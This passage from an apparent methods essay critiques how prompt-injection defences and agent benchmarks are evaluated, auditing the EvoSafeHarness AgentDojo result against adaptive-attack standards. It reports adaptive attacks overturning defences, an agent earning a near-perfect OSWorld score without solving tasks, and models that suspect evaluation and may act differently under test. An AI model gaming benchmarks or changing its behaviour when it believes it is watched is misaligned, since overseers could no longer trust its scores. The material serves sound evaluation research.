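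Some checklist items need adjusting for safety benchmarks. The Agent-Eval Checklist treats a task as flawed if an empty response scores above zero. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, that rule would mark every case in AgentDojo as flawed, because an agent that does nothing never obeys an injection. On a safety benchmark, a do-nothing agent should get a perfect safety score and almost no utility. If it also gets high utility, the tasks or the scoring need fixing.

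None of the three requires an attack designed for the defence, although such attacks overturned most of the results that Nasr and colleagues retested. Under their own standard, which adds this requirement, evaluators should try as hard as possible to break the defence and can report at most that they failed.

Checklists also work best on faults people have seen before. When Zhu and colleagues applied theirs to ten popular benchmarks, seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and none met every reporting criterion. On OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, the main problem they measured was that websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. Wang and colleagues later got a near-perfect score on OSWorld without solving anything. A benchmark can therefore underrate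 honest agents and still be easy to cheat, so its designers need to search for exploits as well as complete a checklist.

Government testers already follow some of these practices. The US centre CAISI developed new attacks for the model it was testing and measured them on held-out tasks. AISI checked its cheating monitor against cases staff had identified by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. In June 2026, AISI announced it was releasing parts of the software behind its evaluations, which gives outsiders more to inspect.

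OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 only partly meets the adaptive check, because OpenAI never trained its attacker, GPT-Red, against the finished model. Outsiders can't repeat the test because they have no access to GPT-Red.

### One claim, checked line by line

Li and colleagues report that EvoSafeHarness, their search for safety harnesses, reached an attack success rate of 0.0% and a utility of 82.8% on AgentDojo. CaMeL, the best-known rival with the same attack success rate, had a utility of 41.0%. Both figures are averages over three models.

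| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, EvoSafeHarness | Utility, no defence | Utility, EvoSafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 20.0% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.1% | 0.0% | 58.6% | 89.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

The nine checks give a mixed verdict:

| Check | What the study reports | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attacker | Controls outside content and may adapt it, but can't change the model, safety harness or judges | Yes |
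| Attack designed for the defence | AgentDojo's stock attack only | No |
| Attack works without the defence | On two of the three models | Partly |
| Reliable scorer | AgentDojo's code checks what the agent did, so there is no judge model to fool | Mostly |
| Scoring code out of reach | The search rejects safety harnesses that alter fixed parts of the test | Mostly |
| Utility | Measured during attacks | Partly |
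| Data the search never saw | 30% of the cases, plus a second benchmark with new tools | Mostly |
| Attempts and uncertainty | No confidence interval for this result | No |
| Open to outside testers | Public code repository | Yes |

Li and colleagues found that the safety harness blocked one known attack in every held-out case on two otherwise vulnerable models, without lowering utility. The harness probably didn't do this by memorising AgentDojo's tools, because it also blocked attacks on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tools and workflows were not used in the search. The attack success rate there was again 0.0%, compared with 12.8% for the undefended models, and utility was 75.0%. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks.

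GLM-5.2 doesn't strengthen the case for low attack success rates (ASR), because the stock attack never worked on it. Nor does this show that GLM-5.2 is safe, since GPT-5 Mini also resisted every stock attack without a defence, yet Nasr and colleagues' search hijacked it in most cases.

The stock attack is also too weak to distinguish between good defences. DRIFT had an attack success rate of 1.7% and a utility of 74.6% in the same test. The difference between success rates of 0.0% and 1.7% matters little if a better attack would defeat both defences.

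Even for this one attack, it is unclear how precise the zero is. Li and colleagues state that the test covered 285 pairs of user task and injection, but several results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro match fractions of 29 and not of 285. For example, 89.7% is 26 out of 29, and Progent's ASR of 13.8% is 4 out of 29. Zero successes in 285 independent cases would put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, while zero in 29 would put it only below about 10%.

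On the study's main benchmark, the safety harness's code can read "threat metadata" about each task, and Li and colleagues describe the AgentDojo interface as analogous. If the metadata reveals which tasks contain an attack, the harness could use it instead of recognising dangerous actions. The critic that reviews each candidate looks for rules tied to the benchmark, which makes this less likely, but the metadata still deserves an outside check.

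The study's largest gap is that it describes an attacker who can adapt, but its only adaptive test used a different benchmark and a different safety harness. Its claim of 0% on AgentDojo therefore applies only to a static attack. PIGuard and MELON also had rates of 0% under static attacks, but the search by Nasr and colleagues got past both in most cases.

EvoSafeHarness may well do better than those two. Most of the safety harnesses that Li and colleagues describe in detail check the agent's actions instead of looking for suspicious text, and defences of that type have held up best so far. That makes the test worth running but doesn't replace it.

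A decisive test would freeze the AgentDojo safety harness and give an attacker its code and policies. The attacker would then run a search like Nasr and colleagues' against each model, with and without the harness, using up to 800 queries per case. If the search hijacked the undefended models in nearly every case but failed in all 100 defended cases, its true attack success rate against the harness would probably be below 3%, and the defence would be ready for testing by human attackers. If the search succeeded as often as Nasr and colleagues' did against PIGuard, the published 0% would apply only to the stock attack.

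An adaptive attack on one safety harness would show whether to believe that harness's benchmark result, but it wouldn't be enough to judge the method that produced the harness. In one experiment, Li and colleagues changed only the AI model that designs the harnesses, and the average attack success rate ranged from 5% to 18%. A claim about the method would need several searches, with an adaptive attack on each resulting harness.

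### The case for fixed benchmarks

Even if adaptive attacks are much more informative, a fixed benchmark is worth keeping, mainly because it lets developers compare models. Two models can be ranked if they face the same prompts under the same rules, but if each faces a separate search, one may look worse only because the search against it went better. A fixed test is also easy to repeat after every update, and a stored attack that starts working again is a clear sign that something has broken.

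One run of GCG takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per prompt, so a larger or constantly changing test would exclude many university groups. Beyer and colleagues, who want larger datasets, concede that small ones can be enough when the effect is large. Fifty prompts were enough to show that attacks tailored to particular models succeed nearly every time. For capability tests, a carefully chosen set of 100 questions can closely predict a model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions.

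They also note that image generation advanced quickly despite flawed metrics. That argument is weaker for safety. A noisy metric can still guide progress if its errors mostly average out, but an attacker looks for the cases that the metric missed.

*Claudini* proposes treating some benchmarks as research environments in which agents search for something new, because a rising score may become less meaningful once agents can optimise directly against the benchmark. Robustness suits this approach because the search produces attack algorithms that remain useful even after the score has reached its maximum.

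A research environment needs sound scoring because scores that agents can inflate would produce false discoveries. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) therefore applies the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, even though it presents its benchmark as a way to probe for discoveries, not as a leaderboard. A separate agent computes each score on a held-out test set with a standard program. An auditing agent reads every run for signs of gaming, and the researchers checked its verdicts against human judgement. The final version of the benchmark closes shortcuts that pilot runs exposed.

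The two uses can support each other. Developers can use a fixed set for comparisons that take little compute, run open-ended searches to find new attacks, and add the best of those attacks to the next version of the fixed set. They still need fresh attacks for the final test, because a defence can overfit to attacks found by search, just as it can to handwritten ones. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their automated attacks as a target for defences.

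### When the model suspects a test

All nine checks assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion, so frequent suspicion doesn't show how much its behaviour changes. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a longer search may only measure that extra care more precisely. The search could also increase the suspicion, since hundreds of strange requests or planted instructions look little like ordinary work.

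Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may carry out a harmful instruction if it believes nobody will get hurt. A successful attack still shows that the model can be made to act that way, but the rate in the test could be higher or lower than the rate in real use.

Evaluators can compare the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. But if the model mentions one in nearly every run, few runs remain for comparison, and those may be unusual in other ways. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests would help, as would checking their results against records of what released models do. Beyer and colleagues suggest studying a model's internal workings as well as its outputs as a direction for research, but they don't test this.
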